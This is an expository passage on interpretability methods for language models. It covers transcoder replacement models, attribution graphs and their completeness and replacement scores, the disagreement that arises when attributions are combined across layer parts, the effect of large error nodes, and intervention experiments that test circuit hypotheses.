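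When a transcoder's predictions replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. To study one prompt, researchers add back the transcoder's errors at every layer and token, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces the original's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the errors differ between prompts.

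An attribution graph represents the local replacement model. Its nodes are tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects them. With attention and normalisation fixed, the effects between nodes are linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input without integration error. The completeness gap at every feature is therefore zero apart from rounding, however poor the transcoder is.

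Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two other scores, which run from 0 to 1. To compute either score, they first take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide each one by their total.

- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over the nodes with more weight for those that influence the output more.
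- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.

Suppose a token feeds feature A, which feeds feature B, which feeds the output, and error nodes supply 20% of the input at each of the three steps. The completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because every step loses a fifth of the influence.

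This explains a large difference in the reported replacement scores. In one pair of example graphs, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Ordinary transcoders need longer chains of features. On a different prompt, the average path from token to output had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, and raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, close to the reported replacement scores.

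These scores ignore signs, unlike the completeness gap. If a feature receives 5 from another feature and +5 and −5 from two error nodes, two-thirds of its input counts as error even though the errors cancel. This makes the scores stricter than a sum, in which large errors can cancel out.

The scores also depend on how much of the graph the researcher keeps, because removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70. The version of the score on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, counts only features that the user has put into groups, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies treat omitted nodes the same way. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators,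 separates truncation errors from errors in its MLP reconstructions. The separation is useful because a better transcoder would reduce reconstruction errors but wouldn't restore parts cut from the graph.

### Combining attributions across parts of a layer

Another way to trace credit through a network is to compute attributions for each part and multiply them. If a token gets half the credit for an attention output, and that output gets half the credit for the layer's output, the token should get a quarter of the credit for the layer's output through that path. Multiplying keeps the total correct but can change the individual attributions.

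If the first part of a network computes u₁ = x₁² and u₂ = x₂ and the second part multiplies them, the whole network computes x₁²·x₂. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients applied to the whole network attributes ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂. Applied to the second part alone, it divides the product equally between u₁ and u₂. Because u₁ depends only on x₁ and u₂ only on x₂, combining the attributions from the two parts gives ½ to each input. Both pairs are exact and add up to 1. They differ because u₁ stays below u₂ until both reach 1 when the inputs rise together, whereas the calculation for the second part raises u₁ and u₂ at the same rate.

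In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) measured this disagreement in BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads (separate attention calculations) per layer. Because an attention head outputs a list of numbers rather than a single score, they divided up the distance between that list and its value at the baseline. For each token, they multiplied its share of each head's output by that head's share of the layer's output, then added the products across the heads. They compared these combined shares with shares computed for the whole layer at once, on 1,700 sentences. Both sets of shares always sum to 1, so checking the totals can't show whether they agree.

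The table shows the smallest average Euclidean distance between the two sets for each whole-layer baseline.

| Whole-layer baseline | Distance |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.769 |
| Every token replaced by the output token's own representation | 0.214 |
| The same, with an estimate added for the output token's own contribution | 0.784 |

Suzuki and colleagues warn against ranking the rows, because changing the baseline also changes the attributions that the combined ones have to match. The rows probably differ because the combined shares leave out what a token contributes by passing straight through. A layer adds its attention output to the token's existing representation, but the calculation for the MLP part holds that representation fixed. With the middle row's baseline, the output token doesn't change along the path, so its own contribution is zero in both calculations and the omission makes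 no difference.

Even a distance of 0.214 is not a close match. With two tokens, it would mean that about 15% of the credit had moved from one to the other, and the exact calculation for x₁²·x₂ gives a similar distance of 0.236. Suzuki and colleagues used 32 steps and don't report whether more would change the result, so integration error may also contribute. Their choice of baseline for the MLP changed the distance by about 0.001 at most, while the baseline for attention had a much larger effect.

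### When an error node is large

How a large error node affects the interpretation of a highly ranked feature depends on where the node sits. If it feeds into the feature, the feature may still have a strong effect on the output, but what activated it is unknown. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for password-stealing software after the request was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had activated those features.

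If the error node feeds directly into the output, the ranking of features is in doubt. Suppose the output receives 4 from feature A, 3 from feature B and 10 from an error node. A ranks first among the learned features, but the 10 might come from a single, more important feature that the transcoder never learned, or from two unlearned features that contribute 14 and −4. Using more integration steps or samples can't resolve this, because the attributions are already exact for the available features.

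A small leftover isn't enough either, because its size depends on what the autoencoder has to reconstruct. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Its relative squared error was 0.097 on those averages but 1.799 on the activations of individual tokens, where outputting all zeros would have scored 1. Yet it found features that an ordinary autoencoder missed. One example was the sentence "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95" (the right answer is 88). The ordinary autoencoder's features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged one also had a feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles. An explanation built from the ordinary features couldn't have attributed anything to the mistake, even if its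 attributions added up exactly.

### Testing features by changing them

Neuronpedia describes attribution graphs as hypotheses about circuits and says that intervention experiments can test these hypotheses. These experiments change a feature's activation in the original model and record what happens. They are the internal version of the removal tests for inputs and have a similar weakness, since the change can produce activations the model would never have on its own.

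Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph was a good but imperfect guide to which effects were large. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model, which agree exactly on the unchanged prompt but can respond quite differently when one feature changes. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a relative squared error of about 0.4. The effects differed more over further layers, especially in size.

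Interventions can also find mechanisms that a graph leaves out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question. It couldn't show why the model picked B over the other letters, because that choice depended on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Further investigation found three features active on correct options, and interventions showed that they were crucial to the choice.

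Marks and colleagues tested whether their features were useful in practice on a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses and was trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person inspected the learned features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. This raised accuracy on balanced test data from 61.9% to 88.5%, and raised the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession from 24.4% to 76.0%. The result is strong evidence that the chosen features, as a group, carried the unwanted information, but it doesn't show that each feature's attribution was the right size.

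The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* have a similar limit. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features together, tried different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. This can confirm that a group of features pushes the output in the predicted direction. To confirm that one feature contributed 4 and another 3, they would need to test each feature separately, at a layer chosen in advance.
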